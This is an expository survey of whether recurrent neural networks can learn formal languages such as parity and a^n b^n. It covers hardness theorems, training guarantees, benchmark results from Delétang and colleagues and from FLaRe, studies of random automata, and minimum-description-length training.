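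To learn parity for inputs of every length, a network usually has to go through such a change. With small initial weights, the network is a contraction, so the effect of its starting state fades over time. In an exact solution that effect has to persist, because parity lacks the echo state property.

Kenji Doya showed in 1993 how a bifurcation can make the loss jump. In his example, which Pascanu and colleagues also discuss, a single sigmoid neuron has a recurrent weight of 5 and training adjusts its offset b. For b between about −2.66 and −2.34, the neuron has two stable output levels. If it starts at the lower level and training raises b past −2.34, that level disappears and the output jumps from 0.28 to 0.89. If training then lowers b, the output stays high until b passes −2.66, where it drops from 0.72 to 0.11. No stable output lies between 0.28 and 0.72, so with this recurrent weight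 the neuron can never settle at a target of 0.5.

Pascanu and colleagues show that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode. A bifurcation elsewhere in the state space may not affect the states that the network visits, and a tiny change in the weights can send the network to a different stable state without creating or removing any stable states. Where gradients explode, the loss surface may contain a steep wall, and a gradient step there can move the weights far away. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shortens the gradient to a fixed length whenever it exceeds a threshold. This keeps the weights near the wall but does nothing for gradients that vanish.

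Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved a direct link between bifurcations and the gradient for a class of networks with rectified linear units. In one kind of bifurcation, a stable state moves off to infinity and the gradient becomes infinite. The gradient falls to zero in another kind, where a stable state meets a boundary at which a unit switches on or off. They report that, in earlier experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, but Rehmer and Kroll did see large gradients at bifurcations.

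The network can also learn the task at a jump. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) analyses what happens just before such a jump. Near the tanh neuron's bifurcation, for example, the factor per step is close to 1, so the effects of a weight change accumulate over time. In a large network, they accumulate in only one or two directions of the state space, which come to dominate the gradient. Parts of the task that benefit from a change in those directions improve rapidly, while others stall or get worse. The analysis holds only near an isolated bifurcation and doesn't predict whether training will reach one.

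### Limits on every efficient learner

The difficulties so far are specific to gradient descent, but Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a limit in 1994 that applies to every efficient method. If certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking the RSA cipher, are hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all small finite automata from labelled strings drawn from arbitrary distributions, or even do slightly better than guessing on all of them.

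The proof shows how an efficient learner could be used to break a public-key cipher. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random messages to produce unlimited examples, each pairing an encrypted message with one bit of the original. A learner trained on these examples could predict that bit for new encrypted messages, which would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant show that an automaton of polynomial size can compute the bit when the input string contains repeated copies of the encrypted message in a suitable form.

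Minsky's construction turns any automaton with m states and two symbols into a recurrent network with 2m neurons. Small recurrent networks can therefore represent all the automata in this theorem, so no efficient training method can learn the whole class of such networks. A larger network, a different architecture or a better optimiser cannot help, because the theorem does not restrict the form of the learner's answer. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar limit for networks in general. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient learner can always match the best network of polynomial size.

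Both results concern the worst case. They do not show that any everyday task is hard, and the difficult strings in the proof are encrypted messages.

### Parity over an unknown subset

A much simpler problem, which doesn't rely on cryptography, is hard for gradient descent. The task is to learn whether a string has an odd number of 1s within a secret subset of its d bits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah prove in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is chosen, and a deeper or wider network does not help.

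The reason is that there are 2^d possible subsets and, on uniformly random strings, their parities are uncorrelated. Write the label as h(x), equal to +1 or −1, and the network's output as p(x). With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to one weight is the average of

p(x) g(x) − h(x) g(x)

where g(x) is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Only the second part depends on the secret subset, and its average is the correlation between h and g. Because the 2^d parities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g². A typical correlation is therefore at most about 2^(−d/2) times the root-mean-square size of g.

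For 50 bits, this is 0.00000003. Random variation would hide a signal this small unless each gradient averaged over roughly 2^50 examples, or about a million billion. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, solves the problem easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and on the order of d examples are enough to solve the equations, as Goel and colleagues note.

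The argument does not rule out every form of gradient descent. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon point out that gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. They show that stochastic gradient descent can do so from specially designed initial weights, which make the network carry out another learning algorithm. Full gradient descent with added noise cannot do this.

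A theorem about the average over targets does not apply to running parity, because the subset is always "all the symbols so far" and there is only one target instead of 2^d. If every step has a label, the task also contains very short problems. The first label equals the first symbol, and the second is the exclusive or of the first two, so neither produces an exponentially small signal. Since the network uses the same weights at every step, weights that correctly handle the four combinations of old state and new symbol can also solve the rest of the string. Labels at every step therefore remove this obstacle, but they do not guarantee that training succeeds.

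Even a single known parity can be hard to learn when the label comes only at the end of a long string. DasGupta, Liu and Siegelmann (2005), in *Neural Networks*, reported that the time backpropagation took to train feedforward networks on parity grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and that nobody had a satisfactory theoretical explanation. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, proving that gradient descent with small perturbations learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above some minimum size, including parity over all bits.

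The initial weights can affect whether gradient descent learns parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that gradient descent can learn parity over all bits when the initial weights are randomly chosen from +1 and −1. For parities over nearly all bits, adding large enough Gaussian noise to those weights can prevent learning. These theorems apply to feedforward networks that receive the whole string at once. They do not show whether the same holds for a recurrent network, which can reuse a two-bit solution at every step.

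### Fitting the weights of a fixed network

Even fitting the training data can be computationally hard. DasGupta and colleagues use the term "loading problem" for deciding whether a network with given connections has any weights that classify every example in a labelled set correctly. For one threshold neuron, the problem can be solved efficiently with linear programming. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-hard for a feedforward network of just three threshold neurons, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Later work extended the result to the clipping function that Siegelmann and Sontag used in their Turing machine simulation.

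The result also covers some very small recurrent networks, because on sequences of length one, a recurrent network with two threshold neurons and a yes-or-no readout is exactly such a three-neuron network. But the proof needs input vectors with many entries, and DasGupta and colleagues note that the problem becomes efficiently solvable when the number of inputs is fixed. The result therefore has little bearing on automata over a two-symbol alphabet, where the difficulty comes from the length of the strings.

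NP-hardness also depends on fixing a particular small network. A larger one may fit the same data easily, and most of the positive results below rely on very large networks. Using a larger network does not avoid the hardness in Kearns and Valiant's theorem, because the theorem concerns predictions on new strings.

### Guarantees for training

Moritz Hardt, Tengyu Ma and Benjamin Recht proved in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent efficiently learns an unknown linear dynamical system from noisy observations, under strong assumptions about the system. Even for linear systems, this is difficult to prove because the output depends on powers of the recurrence matrix, which makes the loss non-convex. These systems apply the same matrix at every step whatever the input, so their output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and no threshold on such a sum can compute parity, even for two bits.

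Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song then proved that networks with rectified linear units can be trained to fit any suitable dataset if the number of neurons is a large enough polynomial in the number of examples and the sequence length. Their theorem covers only the training data. In *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) added a guarantee for new sequences from the same distribution.

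The target functions sum separate contributions from each earlier symbol. A contribution can be any sufficiently smooth function of the symbol and can differ by position, but it cannot depend on the other symbols. Comparing the numbers of a's and b's fits this form, since each a can add 1 and each b subtract 1. Parity does not fit, because the effect of a 1 depends on the symbols before it. For simple smooth functions, the numbers of neurons, examples and training steps grow polynomially with the sequence length.

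The proof depends on a very wide network whose weights barely change during training. For small weight changes, the output is approximately a linear function of those changes, so the loss is approximately convex and has no poor local minima. The proof then shows that some small change produces the target and that stochastic gradient descent does almost as well. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this kind of training "lazy", because it reuses dynamics already present near the starting weights, and contrast it with training that reorganises those dynamics. The guarantee avoids bifurcations, so it does not show how training gets through them.

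Panigrahi and Goyal (2021), in *Learning and Generalization in RNNs*, widened the class of targets. They note that the network in the earlier proof does not use its hidden state. They show that a linear map can approximately recover the whole input sequence from the hidden state of a wide random network. The target can then be any smooth network with one hidden layer that takes the entire sequence as input. This class includes the language of strings with exactly one 1, which Allen-Zhu and Li's class does not.

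The assumptions remain strong. All sequences have the same length, the inputs are scaled down, and the number of neurons grows with the sequence length and with a measure of the target's complexity. Panigrahi and Goyal warn that for some regular languages this complexity may grow faster than any polynomial in the sequence length.

They state that parity has low complexity and that training therefore learns it efficiently. This cannot be true for long strings, by the same dimension count that limits reservoirs. If parity over all n bits had low complexity, so would parity over any subset, because the target network could give the other bits a weight of zero. One network size would then have to work for most of the 2^n parities. The proof approximates each target by a linear function of the trained weight changes. A network of m neurons has only about m² recurrent weights, so m² must be at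 least on the order of 2^n. For 60 bits, that means roughly a billion neurons, so the guarantee is meaningful for parity only on short strings.

A theorem that Lifu Wang and colleagues proved at the same time has a similar limit. According to Panigrahi and Goyal, the resources needed for training under this theorem grow exponentially with the number of symbols that jointly determine the answer, or with the distance those symbols span if that is smaller. For parity over a whole string, both the number and the distance grow with the length of the string.

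*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (late 2025) proves that, for a suitably chosen recurrent network of polynomial size, minimising the usual next-symbol prediction loss gives a language model whose text a test of limited complexity can barely distinguish from the training distribution. The proof assumes that training has minimised the loss, and does not show that gradient descent can do so.

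### Redesigning the network

Several theorems avoid this gap by building the learning algorithm into the architecture. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) takes any network and any algorithm that computes good weights for it from the data, then constructs an extended network on which gradient descent finds exactly those weights.

The extension contains the algorithm as a Turing machine. Welper shapes the loss so that each gradient step carries out one step of the machine. When the machine halts, a last step switches the output back to the original network, which now uses the computed weights. No gradient passes through the original network. That network can be recurrent, provided the dataset has a fixed size.

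This universality theorem for training has the same weakness as those for expressivity. It shows that a suitable design exists, but the designer must already know an algorithm that solves the problem. It also doesn't overcome the limit Kearns and Valiant proved, because gradient descent takes one more step than the algorithm does.

Goel and colleagues remove the need to know the algorithm. Their network applies one small set of weights repeatedly across a grid and through many layers. With so few weights, random initialisation has a constant chance of producing any given short learning program, including one that solves parity over an unknown subset. Restarting many times and keeping the best result on held-out data therefore finds a program that works, but it does so by random guessing rather than by following a gradient. The running time is polynomial, though Goel and colleagues say the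 constants are much too large for practical use.

### Typical tasks

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether most automata, or the ones people care about, are easy to learn. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) shows that, for automata with two symbols and a random transition table, a polynomial-time algorithm learns to predict the labels for all but a vanishing fraction of tables. The result assumes uniformly random training strings, each with one label at the end. It holds for any choice of accepting states, even one made after seeing the table.

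Cheng's algorithm averages the labels after particular short sequences of symbols to work out which hidden states behave differently, then rebuilds the transition table. It is not gradient descent, and it is far from practical. In a simpler version, for strings as long as the number of states n, the size of the first batch of examples grows like n^573,722.

Random automata also differ from parity in that a typical one gradually loses information about its starting state. Cheng proves that if two runs of a random automaton with n states start in different states and read the same random string, the chance that they are still in different states after cn symbols approaches e^(−c) as n grows. For an automaton with 1,000 states, about 37 per cent of strings keep the runs apart for 1,000 symbols, but fewer than 0.1 per cent do so for 7,000. In parity, two runs that start in different states and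 read the same string never reach the same state. An average over random automata may therefore be a poor guide to tasks that require permanent memory.

Typical tasks can also be characterized by the length of their descriptions. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a learning guarantee for regular languages that grows linearly with k, the number of symbols in the regular expression, even though the automaton may need exponentially many states in k. The size of Šíma and Wiedermann's networks is also proportional to the length of the expression. A short description therefore helps with both representing and learning these languages, but neither result shows that gradient descent finds the network.

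None of the guarantees for nonlinear recurrent networks or random automata establishes an exact solution. Allen-Zhu and Li, Panigrahi and Goyal, and Cheng all assume that training and test sequences have the same length. Panigrahi and Goyal knew of no generalisation guarantee for recurrent networks that covered sequences longer than those in training, and expected that such a guarantee would need stronger assumptions about the data.

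## Training experiments on formal languages

Most evidence about what recurrent networks learn comes from experiments. The experimenter usually picks a language with a known automaton, trains a network on short strings, and tests it on longer ones. The results bear on learnability because training determines the weights once the experimenter has fixed the network, data and training algorithm, whereas someone proving an expressivity theorem can choose the weights to suit the language.

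Formal languages suit this design because the experimenter can use the automaton to generate correct answers for any number of strings of any length. Longer test strings are essential because more than one language fits the training strings. For example, a network that computes parity only up to 40 symbols fits short training strings as well as one that computes it at every length. Which solution the network learns depends on the inductive bias of its architecture and training.

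### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 models

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, applied this design to 15 tasks and trained 20,910 models. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite set of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose length is limited by the length of the input. The study tested whether this ranking predicts which networks will generalise to longer strings.

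The main comparison covered five architectures: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and two simple recurrent networks with an added memory. The Stack-RNN can push and pop vectors on a stack, and the Tape-RNN can write to a tape and move along it. The recurrent networks had 256 neurons. Training ran for a million steps on batches of 128 freshly generated strings of 1 to 40 symbols. The test strings had 41 to 500 symbols.

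Delétang and colleagues scored each model by the percentage of output symbols it got right and counted a task as solved at 90 per cent. The table gives each architecture's best score on six of the tasks. Guessing scores 50 per cent, except on cycle navigation and sorting, where it scores 20.

| Task | Memory needed | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
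| Parity | States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Cycle navigation | States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Writing a string twice | Tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | Counters | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

In cycle navigation, the network follows steps left and right around a ring of five positions and reports where it ends up. All four recurrent architectures solved this task and the other three regular ones. Of the 11 harder tasks, the simple network solved none, the LSTM one, the Stack-RNN three and the Tape-RNN seven. The LSTM solved sorting, which needs only a count of each symbol and so fits the counting ability that Weiss and colleagues had described. The transformer solved only sorting and Even Pairs,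 a regular task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match.

These results broadly follow the hierarchy, but the theorems do not fully explain them. No network with finitely many states can reverse strings of every length, but the test strings had at most 500 symbols. A network of 256 neurons with 32 bits each has 8,192 bits of state, in principle more than enough to store 500 binary symbols. A shortage of bits therefore cannot explain the simple network's failure at these lengths.

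Each score in the table is also the highest from all of a model's runs on that task. The simple network and the LSTM each had 30 runs per task, from ten seeds and three learning rates. The transformer had 150 and the Tape-RNN 180, because they had more settings to vary. The transformer's failure on parity is more convincing because none of its 150 runs succeeded, but the Tape-RNN's successes are partly due to its larger number of runs.

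Delétang and colleagues chose the maximum because they considered it a better sign of whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm, and they reported averages over the ten seeds in an appendix. Those averages contradict their statement there that all the networks except transformers solve every regular task perfectly from every seed. The simple network averaged 95.5 per cent on parity with a standard deviation of 14.2, which is what nine perfect runs and one at 55 per cent would give. The LSTM averaged 90.0 per cent on cycle navigation.

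The difference is larger on harder tasks. In one, the network sees a string written twice with one symbol hidden, and has to supply the missing symbol. The Tape-RNN's best run scored 100 per cent, but its average was 66.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23.3. This training procedure can therefore find the solution, but does not do so reliably. These figures would result if about three runs in ten succeeded and the rest scored near chance.

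Delétang and colleagues also examined a simple network trained on parity. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer and the last symbol. They note that two states would be enough in principle and attribute the extra two to the symmetry of the problem. The extra states may also arise because a single layer of neurons cannot compute parity with only two hidden states. Minsky's parity network has the same four states as the trained network.

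### Recognisers and translators

Most of the harder tasks require the network to turn one string into another, for example by reversing it. Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies recognisers, which are machines that accept or reject a string. They argue that the earlier experiments are evidence about an analogous hierarchy of string-to-string functions, which theorists understand less well.

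Delétang and colleagues had acknowledged the distinction. They avoided recognition because there is no general way to choose a finite set of invalid strings that is sufficient for training. They also argued that the same kinds of machine appear in both hierarchies, except that a translating machine produces output as it moves between states. The objection matters little for parity, since reporting whether the number of 1s is odd is the same as recognising the strings with an odd number of 1s. It matters more for reversal, because the inputs and outputs are both arbitrary binary strings, which form a regular language, and only the function between them requires a stack.

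Butoi and colleagues built FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), a benchmark of 18 languages in which the network only accepts or rejects each string. They generate half of the invalid strings at random and make the other half by taking valid strings and inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols. Random strings are often so unlike valid ones that a network can reject them without learning the language, which is harder to do with the edited strings.

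They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. Each language had one fixed training set of 10,000 strings with up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. The benchmark separates inductive bias from expressivity by changing the validation set, the held-out strings that determine when to lower the learning rate, when to stop, and which version of the network to keep:

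- In the test of inductive bias, the validation strings have at most 40 symbols, so nothing in the process indicates how to handle longer strings. The score is the mean of ten runs.
- In the test of expressivity, the validation strings have up to 80 symbols, which favours networks that generalise. The score is the best of 40 runs, ten for each of four loss functions.

The table shows both scores for seven of the languages, as percentages. Guessing scores 50.

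| Language | Simple RNN: mean | Best | LSTM: mean | Best | Transformer: mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 71 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 56 | 60 |
| Even Pairs | 60 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 88 |
| Brackets nested up to three deep | 95 | 100 | 91 | 98 | 70 | 82 |
| Cycle navigation | 93 | 93 | 90 | 93 | 84 | 93 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
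| A string, a marker and its reversal | 70 | 95 | 74 | 95 | 64 | 87 |

The best runs reached 100 per cent only on regular languages and on Majority, which needs a counter. In the test of expressivity, most scores were higher and none were lower, but the architectures ranked the same on almost all the languages. Butoi and colleagues call this consistency remarkable because an architecture's inductive bias could in principle differ greatly from what it can express.

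However, one score is a mean over runs with short validation strings, while the other is a maximum over runs with longer ones. On parity, the simple network's mean of 71 per cent had a standard deviation of 24 points, which is what about four perfect runs and six near chance would give. If so, some networks generalised without the longer validation strings, and the rise to 100 per cent may come mainly from reporting the best run. The LSTM's figures similarly fit about eight successful runs in ten.

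The earlier ranking was reversed on Even Pairs. The simple network averaged 60 per cent here, down from 100 in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, while the transformer averaged 99, up from 67.7. The task barely changed, since both versions require a yes-or-no answer. But the later recurrent networks had more layers and used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and all the later networks, including the transformer, learned from 10,000 strings instead of 128 million. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences caused the reversal, but it shows that a ranking of architectures can depend on details of the training setup.

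### How to read a failure

One successful run shows that training can reach a solution that works at the tested lengths, but not that the solution is exact. Delétang and colleagues note that they could not claim correctness at arbitrary lengths without extracting the automaton from the network. On some tasks they counted as solved, accuracy fell slightly as the strings grew longer, which they attribute to small numerical errors that accumulate from step to step.

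A failure is harder to interpret, even in a test labelled "expressivity". In the FLaRe version of cycle navigation, a valid string is a list of moves around a ring followed by the digit for the final position. The language is regular, but none of the three architectures scored above 93 per cent in 40 runs. Butoi and colleagues found that the networks did poorly on strings with the right format but the wrong digit. By a rough calculation, a network that checked only the format would also score about 93 per cent, because of how the benchmark generates invalid strings. The best networks may therefore have learned nothing about the position.

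Suitable weights exist. An automaton for this language needs seven states, one for each of the five positions, one for a complete valid string and one for anything invalid. With eight symbols, Minsky's construction takes 56 neurons, and steep enough tanh neurons can replace its threshold neurons. The simple networks in the benchmark had about 80 neurons in each layer. The failure therefore comes from training. Larger networks, more data and more edited strings did not fix it. The networks of Delétang and colleagues, which had to produce the final position instead of checking it, solved the corresponding task.

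A network may fail because of the form of the task or because its training strings are too short. Delétang and colleagues trained Stack-RNNs to reverse strings and varied the maximum training length. With a maximum below ten symbols, the networks failed on longer strings, probably because they had memorised the few short ones. Above that, performance improved abruptly. An experimenter who trained only on strings of up to eight symbols might have concluded that the architecture could not learn reversal.

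More runs make a failure more informative, but only about the settings tried. If all 40 runs with one optimiser and one amount of data fail, the chance of success per run with those settings is below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Delétang and colleagues note that when an architecture failed, their training protocol had not found suitable weights, but such weights might still exist.

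High scores can also mislead, because they depend on how hard the invalid strings are to recognise. In Butoi and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's errors on two regular languages were concentrated on invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one. A network could therefore score 95 per cent on a language such as marked reversal by checking the general shape of a string while missing small errors.

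### Random automata

Hand-picked languages such as parity differ in too many ways to show which properties of an automaton make it hard to learn. Borenstein and colleagues therefore generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They drew 20,000 strings from each automaton and split them into training and test sets. On each dataset they trained LSTM and transformer language models of seven sizes, about 15,000 models of each type.

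The study measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over strings drawn from the automaton, of the logarithm of the ratio of a string's probability under the automaton to its probability under the model. It is zero only if the two assign the same probability to every string. The test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings, so the study measured how closely a model matches its target, not how well it handles strings longer than those in training.

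Borenstein and colleagues then used a linear regression to relate the error to the properties of the automaton and the size of the model. They first rescaled every property to have a standard deviation of one, so each coefficient gives the change in error when a property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Property | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the output matrix | 4.10 | 2.99 |
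| Expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| Number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the model's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

For recurrent models, the automaton's rank and the expected length of its strings predicted the error far better than its number of states did. The rank is also the lower bound on the hidden state size a model needs to match the automaton exactly. Automata with more entropy, whose strings are less predictable, were easier to learn. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that imitating something truly random is trivial, while learning latent structure takes more effort.

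For each random transition table, the study created up to eight automata with the same states and transitions but score matrices of different ranks. Because the difficulty of tracking the state was the same within each group, the results are stronger evidence for an effect of rank than a correlation alone. However, they partly reflect what the networks could represent, not just what they learned. Hidden sizes went down to 2 and ranks up to 16, so in many cases the rank bound ruled out an exact match regardless of the training algorithm.

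Part of the effect of length comes from the measure itself, because the divergence for a string is the sum of the divergences at each symbol. The same average error per symbol therefore gives a larger total on a longer string. Summing over symbols cannot explain why the coefficient for transformers is more than three times as large.

The small coefficient for the number of states also needs cautious interpretation. The study used automata with at most 16 states, and its regression included the number of transitions and an upper limit on the rank, both of which depend on the number of states and may account for some of its effect. As a random automaton reads more input, its current state also tends to stop depending on its starting state, which doesn't happen with parity, so the sample may contain few cases in which keeping track of the state is the main difficulty. The study also trained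 every model on the same amount of data, with only two passes through it and no tuning for individual automata.

### Controlling how often a transition appears

To find out how many examples of a transition a network needs, experimenters usually generate many automata, draw a dataset from each, and plot the network's error against the number of times the transition occurred. Changing the automaton, however, changes both the number of examples of each transition and other features of the data, such as the length of the strings. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues name the study by Borenstein and colleagues as an example of a standard method that does not account for this.

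They instead leave the automaton unchanged and fix in advance how many times the chosen transition occurs in the dataset. Drawing datasets until one has the right count would take far too long, because the chance of a match falls exponentially as the required count moves away from the usual one. So they calculate, for every state, the probability that the rest of the string will use the transition exactly 0 times, exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. The sampler first divides the required total among the strings, then uses these probabilities to generate each string.

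Suppose a string must use the transition exactly once more. The automaton normally takes it now with probability 0.2 and takes another transition with probability 0.8. If it takes the transition now, the chance of no further use is 0.5. If it takes another, the chance of exactly one later use is 0.1. The weights are therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the sampler takes the transition now with probability 0.10/0.18, or 56 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. The result is a random string from the same automaton, subject only to the required count.

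Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared the two approaches in three settings. They measured the error separately for the chosen state or symbol, because an average over the whole automaton could hide poor performance on a rare part of it. The first setting was the two-branch automaton with a version of parity in one branch, tested with 200 different choices of its probabilities. The controlled and uncontrolled curves differed even in this small example. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error in the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that. The curves show the best of ten runs for each dataset, so a typical run may do worse.

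In the second setting, which used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, the trend reversed. When the experimenters controlled how many times a symbol appeared, the error on that symbol fell as the number of occurrences rose. Without this control, the error rose to a peak near 250 occurrences and then fell. The initial rise occurred because automata that produce so few occurrences are unusual and happen to be easier to learn, not because the added examples made the symbol harder to learn.

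The new experiments weaken any causal reading of the regression coefficients. For example, when the number of strings is fixed, an automaton whose strings are longer on average also gives the network more symbols to learn from. The experiments do not overturn the finding about rank, because they controlled occurrence counts and did not test rank.

The third setting used a single random automaton with 40 states and varied only its probabilities, so differences in the transition table could not cause any gap between the curves. A gap still appeared at most of the states examined. At three of them, with few examples, the controlled and uncontrolled estimates differed by a factor of around ten or more. The curves varied sharply from state to state, and the LSTM and the transformer had their highest errors at different states. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one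 size, without searching over settings, so they present these curves as a demonstration of the method and not as a thorough comparison of LSTMs and transformers.

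## How supervision, data and the loss change what is learned

A training run can miss an exact solution for two reasons. The first is that the search doesn't reach the exact weights even though they have the lowest loss, as with vanishing gradients or parity over an unknown subset. Better optimisers and more runs can fix this. The second is that other weights have a lower loss, in which case a better search would only lead further from the exact solution.

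### An exact solution with a higher loss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used the language a^n b^n to look for a fault in the loss. They hand-built an LSTM with three memory cells that gives each possible next symbol exactly the right probability. One cell tracks the number of a's minus the number of b's, following the method of Weiss and colleagues. Offsets of 127 hold that cell's gates at 1, so the count does not drift the way it did in the LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained.

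They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the random seed and the methods for preventing overfitting. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and selected using strings with 22 to 71 a's. It was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

The table shows the lowest loss that Lan and colleagues found near the hand-built network and near each of two trained ones, in a two-dimensional slice of weight space. Cross-entropy is the usual negative-logarithm loss, averaged over the symbols. L1 adds the sum of the absolute weights and L2 the sum of their squares, here multiplied by 0.1.

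| Loss | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Because the training strings are a random sample, cross-entropy does not favour the exact network. After each a, the generator produces another a with probability 0.7. If 75 per cent of the sampled strings that reach a fifth a have a sixth, a network that predicts 0.75 at that point has a lower training loss than one that predicts 0.7. Early stopping limits this overfitting by ending training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving, before the training loss reaches its minimum.

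The L1 and L2 penalties make things worse, because the hand-built network needs large weights to hold its gates at 1. Weights of about 20, instead of 127, would also round the gates to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and would cut the L2 penalty roughly 40-fold, but it would still be about 20 times the trained network's. The penalties are also very strong. Even at 0.1, the weakest setting in the study, the trained network's L2 term is more than 100 times its cross-entropy, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the much weaker penalties in common use.

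Lan and colleagues conclude that networks fail to reach exact solutions because of the training objective, not bad luck in training. Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that, for a single-layer ReLU network, the exact counting solution is not an optimum of two common losses.

This argument assumes that the next symbol is random. In parity, the input determines every label, so an exact network can bring the loss as close to zero as any wrong one can, and the problem is that the loss does not distinguish between them.

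### Counting bits

Lan and colleagues propose replacing penalties on large weights with the network's description length, the number of bits needed to write the network down. The full objective adds the bits needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. Minimizing this total follows the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

To measure the length, they write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator, using more bits for larger whole numbers. The weight 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.347, or 347/1000, takes about 41. A small weight can therefore take more bits than a large one, which makes sense because a small number can hold a lot of information, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks.

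A network needs precise weights to match the accidental frequencies in a sample, and under this objective the precision is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the encoded network. In the table, the network trained without early stopping has a cross-entropy 0.001 lower than that of the hand-built network. This difference would save fewer than 20 bits on 950 strings, but the trained network's total description length is almost 2,000 bits higher.

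The hand-built network had the lowest description length in the slice around it, but this is an easy test for the objective, because moving a simple weight such as 127 by a random amount nearly always gives a fraction that takes more bits to encode. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a worse network with a shorter description might exist elsewhere.

A more direct test is to start training at an exact solution and see whether the network stays there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this for six languages. Gradient descent moved the network away from the solution in all three languages where it was tried. With no penalty, the test loss rose only slightly, for example from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent above the optimum on a^n b^n. It rose more with strong L1 and L2 penalties, from 0.8 per cent to 5.0 and 4.4 per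 cent respectively on nested brackets of one type. These losses are a poor measure of performance on long strings, because the test weights each string by its probability, and strings with more than 20 a's carry less than 0.1 per cent of the weight.

Gradient descent can't minimise description length, because description length jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones. On nested brackets of two types, the resulting networks had a test loss 2.0 per cent above the optimum when the algorithm minimised description length, and 12.5 to 21.3 per cent above it with the other objectives.

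Even the 2.0 per cent result shows that minimising description length can lead to an approximation. The algorithm started with an exact network of 579 bits and replaced it with an inexact one of 327 bits, which needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. With enough data, the exact network would give the shorter total description, because the number of extra bits needed to encode the data with the inexact network grows with the number of strings, while the difference in network size stays the same.

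This kind of search can also find exact solutions without being given them. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) found small networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and addition, and proved that they are correct for inputs of any length. But the search takes much more computation than gradient descent. Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours for each genetic run, while their gradient descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

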